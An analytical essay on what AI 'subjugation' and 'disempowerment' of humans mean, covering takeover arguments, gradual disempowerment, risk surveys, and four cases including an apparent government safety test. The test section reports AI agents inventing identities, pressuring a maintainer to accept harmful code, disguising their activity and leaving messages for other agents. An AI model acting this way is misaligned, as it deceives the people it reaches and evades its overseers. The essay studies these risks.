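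| Measure | Blocked options | Unused power | False belief | Altered desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option count | Yes | No | No | No |
| Empowerment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure for one person | Yes | Only through the caution it causes | Only if it keeps her from achieving goals | No |
| Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure for a group | Yes, but other people's gains can hide it | Only through the caution it causes | Only if it keeps people from achieving goals | No |
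| Oberman's guarantee | Yes | Yes | Only as reliance on advice | No |
| Oberman's loss, $\mathrm{Dis}_t$ | If they cost her something she valued | Not if the adviser is kind | Only if following advice costs her something she valued | No |

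## Claims about humanity as a whole

A group can lack a freedom that each of its members has. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key, which lets out only the first person to use it. Each of the ten is free to leave as long as nobody else tries for the key, but they are not free to leave together. Conversely, an electorate can remove a government, though hardly any voter could do so alone.

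In MacCallum's formula, *x* can be a person or a group. "AI will subjugate humanity" could therefore be a claim about each person or about what people can do together, and evidence for one claim may not support the other.

### Two worlds

In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Suppose everyone on Earth lives as they please, so Ana goes out when she likes, votes and sees her sister. But no human has any say in the rest of the galaxy, where nearly everything happens. Bales would call humanity largely disenfranchised, because humans have lost their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

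Under the list-based definition, nobody in this world is subjugated unless the list includes a say in civilisation's course. Nussbaum's list includes political participation, but she means participation in the choices that govern a person's own life, and plans for distant stars may never affect Ana's life.

How much the AI systems dominate people depends on why they leave Earth alone. Bales suggests two possible reasons. The systems might have some concern for human flourishing, in which case people depend on their goodwill, as a kind master's slave does. Or humans might have weapons that could survive a first attack and do terrible damage in return, so that Earth isn't worth the risk. Humanity has equally little influence over the galaxy in both cases, but the weapons give people some protection that doesn't depend on goodwill, so the systems dominate them less.

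Suppose a hundred people command all AI systems and use them to keep everyone else locked in housing blocks. Nearly everyone is subjugated under both the list definition and the domination definition. But humanity is not disenfranchised, because the AI systems are only tools of those hundred people, and Bales counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence.

| Definition | Free people on Earth, AI runs the galaxy | A hundred people rule, the rest are locked in |
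|---|---|---|
| Subjugation by list | Nobody, unless the list includes a say in civilisation's course | Nearly everyone |
| Subjugation by domination | Depends on what keeps the AI systems away | Nearly everyone |
| Subjugation by distorted belief and desire | These facts don't settle it | These facts don't settle it |
| Disenfranchisement of humanity | Yes | No |

If the AI systems overthrew the hundred, unlocked every door and began running civilisation, billions of people would gain their freedom but humanity would lose its influence. Anyone who wanted to prevent disenfranchisement no matter what would have to side with the hundred. Bales avoids that conclusion by leaving open whether disenfranchisement is always bad, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from the loss of democratic control.

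AI systems could also shape what people want and then carry out whatever they vote for. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, because people still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar problems. Such influence could be subjugation by distorted belief and desire if it affected enough of people's lives.

### From powerful AI to powerless humans

It can seem obvious that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it. Bales shows that a simple argument for this uses "power" in two senses:

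1. When one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore others, probably including humans, will lose power.

The first premise is true of illegitimate power-over. The usual evidence for the second is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that a wide variety of goals give a system reason to acquire generally useful things such as money and technology. But that thesis concerns power-to, which one party can gain without another losing it. Bales does not call even power-over "zero-sum", because that would require a common unit in which one side's gains and the other's losses add up to zero.

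A better argument must include an account of how AI systems would gain or use power. They might take scarce resources, control people whose labour is useful to them or who might resist them, or change the physical world in ways that make it harder to live in. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A system that needs human labour may get it more easily through trade than by force. People would retaliate against force, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if there were several powerful systems, people might ally with some against others. Trade can also give one side power over the other, as critics of international lenders complain, but anyone who forecasts disempowerment through trade must explain how it would happen.

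Bales ends with ten claims that would strengthen the case for radical disempowerment:

- *Goals.* Some AI systems will be driven by goals. Some of those goals will cover long periods and large scales. Humans will not control them well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing. The goals will give the systems reason to seek power.
- *Means.* The systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks and will outnumber them, and people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power.
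- *Circumstances.* There will be a Goldilocks zone, in which the systems can overpower people but still need or fear them. Force will work better than cooperation. The systems will gain power-to in ways that cost other people theirs.

Radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten claims to be true, and it wouldn't be guaranteed even if they were. But more extreme predictions need stronger versions of these claims. Controlling civilisation would not help a system advise on one share trade. For humans to lose nearly all their influence, some systems would probably need goals that no amount of resources could satisfy, and enough power to take most of the resources that exist. Bales mentions an exception in which systems with modest goals sign a binding contract to seize control and share the benefits, but this also assumes that the systems are very powerful and good at coordinating.

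Bales thinks the existing arguments for such strong assumptions are speculative. He is sceptical of AI takeover himself, but regards the matter as unsettled.

### Boudry on domesticated AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gives a different reason to expect AI systems to seek power. He argues that competition in a ruthless market already subjects AI systems to a kind of natural selection, which will give them the drives for self-preservation and dominance that evolved animals have.

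Maarten Boudry, in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, replies that the domestication of animals is a better comparison. Dogs also descend from animals shaped by natural selection, but people bred them to be friendly and obedient. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, extend the argument with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. They argue that the more that intelligent planners choose which variants survive, the less reason there is to expect selfish ones. Boudry concedes that AI systems could become very dangerous if people let them "go feral" and evolve blindly. Brennan-Marquez's essay also uses the idea of domestication, but there the AGI domesticates humans.

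The argument is a good reply to Hendrycks, but breeders get only the traits they select for, plus any side effects. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems. A company that selects whichever chatbot keeps users talking longest could end up with one that pesters people who say goodbye, as several of the companion apps did, even if nobody wanted a manipulative product.

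The argument also does not refute the instrumental convergence thesis, which does not depend on evolution. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. Boudry responds to the thesis separately in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he says that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

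If Boudry is right, AI systems are less likely to push people below the thresholds on a list on their own initiative, but the hundred rulers could still use perfectly docile systems to do so. His argument does not affect the definition by domination, because a system with no tendency to interfere still dominates people if it could interfere and they could not stop it. It also does not affect the definition by distorted belief and desire, because an assistant that agrees with a user's delusions may be pleasing her as its developers selected it to do.

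### Institutions that stop needing people

Humanity might lose its influence even if AI systems are docile. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any system seizing power, as AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and government.

The paper starts with why these institutions serve people now. People have explicit controls over them, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

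Suppose a government gets nine tenths of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would cut off most of that revenue, so the government has a strong reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. If firms run by AI come to pay nine tenths of the taxes, the government could ignore a strike. If AI systems also do the work of its police and clerks, there are no human officials in those jobs to refuse an order. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the results. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and often answer less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

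Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a firm that keeps its human managers may lose to one that replaces them. When humans lose influence in one area, they are also more likely to lose it in another. AI-run firms with money can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can make those laws popular.

Critics reply that owners can benefit from things they don't understand. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies do but still receive dividends. If humans still own the firms that AI systems run, the profits should go to humans, who could spend them as they like. That might leave a few people with enormous power and everybody else with very little, but it would be closer to the world of the hundred rulers than to the disenfranchisement of humanity.

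One of the paper's authors agreed that shareholders and many chief executives already understand little of what happens in their companies, and added that politicians already leave some harmful systems in place. The author could imagine serious disempowerment even if most of the safeguards the critics rely on held. The author thought the safeguard most likely to fail first was the refusal to give AI systems legal rights. If AI systems could own property, the profits would no longer have to go to humans. The critics still want a plausible step-by-step account of how owners would lose their purchasing power. The paper's best material for such an account is the links between areas. A share is worth only what courts and police will enforce, and a state that no longer needs its shareholders has less reason to protect them. But nobody has shown that states would behave this way towards people with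 so much money.

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues concerns influence that people have together, so even people with little influence of their own have something to lose. Ana's vote has never decided an election, and no company would notice if she stopped buying its soap. No single taxpayer matters to the government in the example either, but it depends on taxpayers in general, which gives it a reason to build Ana's hospital whether or not she votes.

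A third objection is that people could prevent all this if each AI system did what its user wanted, because they could ask their systems where events were heading and how to change course. This would help if people didn't know about the danger. It would help less if they knew but each had more to gain by going along, or if they wanted cheap services now more than influence later, because systems that faithfully served those wishes would not prevent the loss of influence.

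If gradual disempowerment happened, it might be hard to name a subjugator. Thousands of firms and agencies that each made a reasonable decision to automate are not one party, just as the ten unconnected systems that each took a little from Ana were not. Humanity could therefore lose its influence without anyone having subjugated it, as the list defines subjugation.

### When a loss is permanent

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could irreversibly lose influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats irreversibility as a separate condition, so people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. They might still keep their formal authority, for example by signing decisions they can no longer change.

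Suppose that AI systems run the ports, power stations and courts in two countries, and that citizens of both have equally little influence. The first country still trains engineers and switches to manual operation for one day a year. In the second, nobody remembers how anything works. Today's level of agency is the same in both, so the paper uses another quantity for the chance of avoiding a permanent loss:

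$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

$F$ is the dangerous process, such as handing the ports and courts to AI systems. $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful influence, and the $c$ means that this loss does not happen. If $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is 0.3, the estimated chance of permanent loss is 70%, but that doesn't show that people have already permanently lost any influence. Even a century without recovery wouldn't show this, because people might still recover later. A claim that the loss is permanent needs evidence about why people can't regain influence by any means. If people operate the systems manually for one day each year, that is evidence that they still have at least one way to regain it.

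The paper uses the condition to decide whether something is an existential catastrophe, and it is appropriate for that, but it would be a bad condition for subjugation. If a system confined people for sixty years and their grandchildren then escaped, the system would still have subjugated the grandparents. The *Kunarac* judgment likewise sets no minimum duration for enslavement.

"Realistic means" also does not specify whose means count. The hundred rulers could restore everyone's influence tomorrow by unlocking the doors. If that counts as a realistic means, the loss is not permanent as long as the rulers can still do it, even if they never will. The paper leaves this choice to whoever applies its measure.

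### What the survey question asks

The best-known figures for this kind of risk come from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

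AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *FAQ* describes its surveys as very similar, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth, describes the question in matching terms. The median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

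Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests, and the mean rose by only about two percentage points. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If slightly more of them had chosen 5%, the median would have been lower, although opinion as a whole would have hardly changed.

It is also unclear what the respondents were estimating. Consider a researcher who gives human extinction a probability of 2%, the world where AI runs the galaxy 20%, and the world of the hundred rulers 5%. She assumes that no two of these can both happen and that the last two would be permanent. Her answer depends on what she takes "disempowerment of the human species" to mean:

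| What she counts, besides extinction | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Neither of the other worlds | 2% |
| Most people losing power over their own lives | 7% |
| Humans losing influence over civilisation | 22% |
| Either kind of loss | 27% |

Her expectations about the future are the same in every row, but the answers differ by far more than the medians of the last two surveys do.

"Similarly" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the disempowerment is as lasting and as complete as extinction, or that it is as bad. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 results and summarised them as probabilities of outcomes "as bad as human extinction". A researcher who expects people to live happily on Earth while AI runs the galaxy might call humanity's loss of influence permanent and severe, but consider it far less bad than everyone dying.

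Other answers in the fourth survey suggest that many respondents were worried about humans misusing AI. According to Portfolio, around 70% thought that authoritarian regimes' use of AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. These questions asked about concern over the next thirty years rather than probability, so the answers don't show how respondents interpreted the question about disempowerment.

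A newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts used clearer wording. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that *Svenska Dagbladet* asked about extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI before 2050. This wording specifies both the loss and a date. It seems to include the world where AI runs the galaxy and to exclude the case of the hundred rulers, where some humans still control the future. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, and others thought it was low. But the poll combines loss of control with extinction, so we can't tell from its figures how likely the respondents thought either one was.

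Researchers have reused the AI Impacts question without settling what it means. At a public event at Harvard, where the audience answered an adapted version, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, probably in part because people worried about AI were more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the question. With little extra effort, surveys could find out which kind of disempowerment respondents have in mind by asking separately about extinction, the loss of human influence over civilisation, and the confinement of most people by a few. Asking the existing question of more people or AI models will not reveal this.

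## Testing the definitions on four real cases

A forecast can leave open what people would lose. An account of something that has already happened can't, because there are judgments, fines and logs to check it against. Six questions bring out what such an account needs. They are a synthesis made for this reference from the definitions above, and no court or philosopher uses them as a set:

1. Who is affected?
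2. What exactly can they no longer do?
3. By what means?
4. Compared with what baseline?
5. Can they contest it or leave?
6. Does it last?

How much each of these answers matters depends on the definition. A definition by list depends mainly on what people can no longer do, a definition by domination on whether they can contest the power or leave, and a definition by distorted belief and desire on the means used. Whether there is a loss depends on the baseline, and how bad the loss is depends partly on how long it lasts.

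### Uber and Ola

Uber and Ola match taxi passengers with drivers through an app, and a driver whose account stops working gets no passengers. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes four drivers who each got a message saying that Uber had deactivated their account for fraud. Three of the messages didn't describe the alleged fraud. Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final. According to *April 2023*, a case summary by WageIndicator, nobody from the company spoke to the drivers or heard their side.

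The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally forbids organisations to let software alone make decisions that seriously affect people. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on two cases against Uber and one against Ola. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which no Dutch court had done before (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). In the Uber cases, the court accepted the company's account that staff in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it as suspicious.

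In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that account. Turner (2023), writing for the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had seen no examples of the Kraków team contacting drivers after a temporary block and deciding their cases on the basis of a conversation, and no figures on how often this happened.

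An auditor could examine other human reviews in the same way, by measuring how often the reviewers reverse the software's decisions. A low rate isn't conclusive, since accurate software would leave them little to reverse. The auditor could also include some cases that the software has flagged wrongly and see whether the reviewers catch them.

The drivers won the right to know which factors the companies' systems considered and roughly how much weight each received, according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three rulings. Trade secrets could justify withholding some details, but not everything. The court refused one driver's request, and it limited the right to decisions that software makes entirely by itself. Metikoš thinks this limit is a mistake, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. Business & Human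 Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* reports that the court still counted assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, scoring them for likely fraud and deactivating their accounts as automated decisions.

The blocked drivers could no longer earn money through Uber. They could still drive, so how much they lost depended on who else would hire them. A driver who also worked for two rival apps might have lost a third of his income, while one who had leased a car to work only for Uber might have lost all of it. The software blocked drivers by closing their accounts. Uber had given it discretion over whom to block, so the software was Uber's delegate and Uber is answerable for the result.

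Every blocked driver was worse off than the day before. We could also compare them with drivers at a firm where a manager hears the accused before deciding. That manager would also have dismissed the drivers who really cheated, so for them the software changed only the procedure. An innocent driver might have kept his account if somebody had listened to him. The claim that the software took away these drivers' work is therefore true of some and doubtful of others, and we could tell which only from the individual files.

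The drivers could contest the decision, but slowly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied with the April ruling. The court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for every further day it failed to comply. A separate complaint took longer. In 2020, a French human rights association complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that this complaint led the Dutch Data Protection Authority to fine Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The Dutch authority found that Uber had blocked drivers without any human involvement, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

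Uber says it will appeal. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating a permanent deactivation and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The dispute about permanent deactivations affects how long the restriction lasted, but a driver who can't work for three days is still restricted during that time. The number of drivers matters to a claim about drivers in general, but not to a claim about what happened to any one of the 126.

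A class action now extends the complaint from blocked accounts to pay. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ of the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International, alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides which rides drivers are offered and what they earn. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, with an average fall of €7,508 a year. For British drivers, the figures are 66.7% and £5,337. No court has tested these estimates, and the data come from drivers who asked to see their own records, so the sample may not be typical. If the Dutch figure is right, about half the drivers did not see their hourly earnings fall, which makes this a much weaker case of restriction than a closed account. Still, the economists could estimate the losses only because drivers had obtained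 their records.

EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The right to an explanation also covers decisions that software only supported, which meets Metikoš's objection for platform workers. Platforms must employ reviewers with authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. A reviewer who had to approve 300 suspensions in a morning would have that authority but no time to use it, so auditors will still need to check what reviewers do. The directive won't protect drivers in London, where most of those who sued in Amsterdam worked.

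Under the list-based definition, losing an Uber account does not subjugate a driver who can find similar work. If Uber controlled nearly all the bookings in his city and he had no other trade, the company could hold him below a threshold for control over his environment. Nussbaum includes the ability to seek work on equal terms with others in that control. None of the sources shows that this happened to the drivers in these cases.

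The argument that Uber dominated its drivers is stronger. Uber could take away a driver's income "from one moment to the next", as the Dutch authority's deputy chair put it, and the driver had no effective way to stop it. This was also true of drivers whom Uber never blocked. The courts have since reduced Uber's power but not removed it, because a driver who would need three years to learn why he lost his job will probably still be careful not to displease the company.

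An old-fashioned taxi boss who could sack a driver on a whim would dominate him too, but automation makes this power easier to use. A boss has to spend time on each dismissal and may have to face the driver, while software can block a thousand accounts overnight. If domination is greater when interference is easier, as Simpson reports Pettit to hold, automation increased it. The dominating party is still Uber, which uses the software as a tool. Nothing in the case suggests that the software distorted the drivers' wishes, though many of them did not know how it assessed them.

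### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People often describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as the work of an algorithm. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. Some lost their homes. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

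The software was a risk classification model that the Tax Administration introduced in 2013. It scored each application for how likely it was to be wrong, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The model's scores therefore determined whom officials would examine, in a discriminatory way, but the model did not stop anyone's benefits or set anyone's debt.

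Officials stopped the payments. They asked parents for proof, sometimes without saying what was missing, and treated small errors as signs of fraud. They refused a normal repayment plan to any parent they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. They also used methods that didn't need the model. In the CAF 11 investigation, they stopped the benefits of around 300 families because the families used a childminding agency under suspicion.

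The debts were this large because of how the Tax Administration and the courts interpreted the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs. Under the "all or nothing" interpretation, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share lost the whole benefit for the year. For example, if she received €9,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove she had paid only €900, she would have to repay the full €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this interpretation until October 2019, and later admitted that it had done so for too long.

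We can estimate the software's share by changing one element at a time and asking what would have happened to this parent:

| What is changed | Would officials check her? | What would she owe? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and her score is high | Yes | €9,000 |
| Officials pick applications at random | Only by chance | €9,000 if they do |
| The law reduces the benefit in proportion | Yes | A small part of the €9,000 |
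| Officials must hear her before they stop payments | Yes | €9,000, unless she finds proof of the missing €100 |

The model therefore had a large effect on which parents suffered, but much less on how badly they suffered. It had little or no effect on the families in CAF 11, because officials identified them through their childminding agency. The model still did harm, because parents without Dutch nationality would have suffered less often if the same number of checks had fallen on parents at random. In 2021, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million for unlawfully processing data about nationality. But humans also chose to include nationality in the model, so even the discrimination was only partly due to the software.

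But a score can amount to a decision if the people who receive it always follow it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *SCHUFA* (December 2023) that a company that calculates a credit score is making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, the Dutch model's role would depend on how many high-scoring parents the officials cleared. If they cleared half, the model was mostly selecting cases for them to review. If they cleared hardly any and couldn't say why, it came close to deciding who was a fraudster, although the law still set the penalty.

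The affected parents could no longer pay for childcare out of their benefits, and the debt left many unable to pay rent or keep their savings. They were worse off than they should have been under the law, and worse off even than they would have been with no benefit system, which is Frankfurt's subtraction baseline. A parent who had never received €9,000 could have made other arrangements, but these parents had already spent it on a childminder when the state asked for it back.

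Parents had the right to object and then go to court, but the Tax Administration withheld documents or handed over files with most of the text blacked out, and the Council of State applied the strict reading to those whose cases got that far. Parents also could not leave the way a driver can leave Uber, because a country has only one tax authority. For many of them the ordeal lasted years, and the compensation that began afterwards did not restore the homes and marriages that some had lost.

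The hardest-hit parents meet the definition by list. Their control over their own property and homes fell below any reasonable threshold, and the Tax Administration kept it there by continuing to collect repayments. They also meet the definition by domination, as do parents who received benefits without ever being checked, because officials could have ruined them over a small error and no court would have stopped it. They don't meet the definition by distorted belief and desire, because most of the false beliefs were held by officials and judges, who took innocent people for fraudsters. This is the clearest case of subjugation among the four, but the Dutch state subjugated the parents and could have done much of it using paper records.

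### The maintainer who refused

Uber's software and the Dutch model did roughly what their owners wanted, but in July 2026 some AI agents in a British test did things nobody had asked them to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models before release, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

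In the most serious run, the agent tried to get a harmful change accepted into a real open-source project, a program whose code anybody can use. It looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities. It used these identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it rewrote its earlier activity to make it look innocent and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the episode lasted 34.5 hours.

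The agent also sent messages to several people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

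The maintainer could still do everything he could do before the agent contacted him, so the agent did not restrict him. It did try to deceive him about what approving the change would do and how many people supported it, which was interference even though it failed. In the baseline without the agent, he would have received no such request and would have saved some time. He could contest the interference by saying no, and he did. It ended when AISI stopped the test.

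The case meets none of the three definitions. The maintainer lost no capability. The agent needed his approval to have the change accepted, so he controlled any power it had over his decision. Even if he had believed everything the agent told him, one false belief about one piece of code would not have governed a large part of his life. If the agent had succeeded, the change would have mattered a great deal to people who later installed the program and, depending on what the code did, might have restricted them.

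It is harder to say whether the agent acted independently. No one told it to deceive anybody, but AISI set the goal, gave it internet access, and did not tell it to avoid approaching people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way when they had everything they needed. The agent therefore falls somewhere between a delegate that took its instructions too far and a system that acted against them. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model realised it was acting against real people. That uncertainty affects what we should expect of the model elsewhere, but the maintainer was deceived whether or not the agent knew he was real.

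Most of what is known comes from AISI, which was investigating its own test. Scientific American could not interview the institute's staff because the government did not make them available. AISI plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI has little reason to invent a failure of its own and publish it in this detail, but it might have missed something or judged its own precautions too favourably.

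### No body and an off switch

The agents in AISI's test had no bodies, and AISI switched them off. This makes the test a good place to examine the common objection that an AI can't restrict anyone because it has no body, and that somebody would switch it off if it became a nuisance.

The point about bodies proves too much. Banks and tax authorities have no bodies either. They act through records that other people and machines obey, and through employees. An AI system can affect people by the same routes:

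- *Accounts.* A driver needs a working account to earn, and Uber's software could close it. The agent in AISI's test opened accounts of its own and used them to pose as several people.
- *Payments.* Stopping a payment can be worse than locking a door, as the Dutch parents found. An AI system can also receive money and so pay others to act for it.
- *Infrastructure.* Ana's system controls a lock. Many other programs may rely on one open-source project, so whoever changes the project can reach people who have never heard of it.
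- *Other people.* An AI system that can't do something itself can ask, pay, threaten or trick someone who can. The maintainer was valuable to the agent because he had the authority to accept the change.

An agent may already be using some of these routes commercially. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* relays a report by the security company Socket about an AI agent that contributed to open-source projects and then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting. It took payment in cryptocurrency and did not say on its website that it was an AI. Socket sells protection against this kind of activity, and outsiders can't easily confirm that no human was directing the agent. As described, the agent restricted nobody, but it had accounts, a way to receive money and a reason for strangers to answer its emails.

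A more serious point is that an off switch protects people only once someone knows to use it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment. But the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and the alert came on the morning of the 28th, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no live monitoring of the test.

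It also matters who can turn the AI off. The maintainer could not stop the agent and did not know that AISI was running it. Uber and the Dutch Tax Administration could have turned off their software at any time, but no driver or parent could. People who say that "we" can always switch an AI off usually mean its operator, who may be content with what the AI is doing.

Some effects also continue after the machine has stopped. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what was left. In the Dutch case, turning off the risk model would not have cancelled any debts.

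The off switch is still useful, and is probably the main reason the maintainer's trouble lasted hours rather than years. To gain lasting control over people, an AI system would have to become hard to switch off, and the agents in AISI's test were far from that. A system could become hard to switch off by running something people couldn't do without, as in Minsky's 1970 picture of a country that depends on its computers.

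The objection is also right that trying to restrict someone is different from doing it, and the serious attempts all failed. AISI ran Mythos 5 43 times, and in nine of those runs (about 21%) it did something unsanctioned on the live internet. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run out of 35 (about 3%), which included both of its actions. These rates count attempts made under conditions that made trying easy, and they come from a few connected episodes, so they would be poor predictors of behaviour in ordinary use.

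How reassuring that is depends on why the attempts failed. A handle that always draws back the bolt would protect Ana from any system, however clever, but the maintainer had no such safeguard. He was attentive, and a member of the public who distrusted the code examined it in a secure environment, but AISI says that in several cases the attempt failed narrowly and the outcome depended on people being vigilant. A tired maintainer might have said yes. The Decoder also notes earlier incidents in which models being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic gained internet access and carried out malicious actions, so a failed attempt in July does not show that such attempts always fail. The case shows that an AI without a body can interfere with people, but it is not an example of an AI restricting someone on its own initiative.

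### GPT-6 Astra and its selected users

In the last case, nobody loses anything they had before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full abilities. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it plans to widen access and relax the safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

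The people affected are members of the public who want such help, including criminals but also people such as the owner of a small web shop who wants to find her site's weaknesses before someone else does. She can't have Astra do the advanced part of this work, but she can still do it herself, hire a security tester or use another company's model. Like the neighbour who would not drive Ana to the station, OpenAI takes none of these options away by refusing.

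Whether she has lost anything depends on the baseline. Nobody had Astra's help before September 2026, so she has lost nothing since August, but she now has less than the selected users. That would be a restriction if OpenAI owed her equal access, and it is hard to see why it would, given the harm others could do with the same tool. She could still end up worse off than in August. Suppose she and a large bank both used to take thirty days to find and repair a flaw, and the bank now takes two with Astra. If attackers then switch from banks to web shops, her risk rises even though her site is unchanged. The attackers would be responsible for most of that loss, but it is a reason to give defenders of small sites some access too.

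OpenAI decides who gets the full version, and the model applies OpenAI's rule to each request. The shop owner can ask for access or go elsewhere. The published plans give her no right to have an outsider review a refusal. OpenAI says it intends to loosen the limits, but it could also tighten them.

None of the definitions fits the shop owner's case. The refusal leaves her capabilities unchanged. She does not yet depend on Astra, so OpenAI's power to refuse her gives it little control over how she lives. If thousands of small firms let their own security staff go and relied on Astra for five years, OpenAI could endanger them by withdrawing it, and a republican would then ask who could stop OpenAI from doing so. An open refusal also does not interfere with the shop owner, because she knows that she has to look elsewhere. If the model instead gave her a deliberately weak answer and called it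 a full check, it would interfere with her by misrepresenting her options.

A company that can decide who may use the most capable tools does hold concentrated power, and some people would still call that domination. The concern about power is about what OpenAI and its selected users can do to everyone else. The shop owner has more reason to worry about an approved user using Astra against her than about the refusal.

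### The cases side by side

| | Uber and Ola drivers | Dutch parents | The maintainer | Astra's public users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Blocked drivers; for domination, every driver on the app | Tens of thousands of parents; for domination, everyone receiving the benefit | One maintainer and a few others | People who want advanced cyber help |
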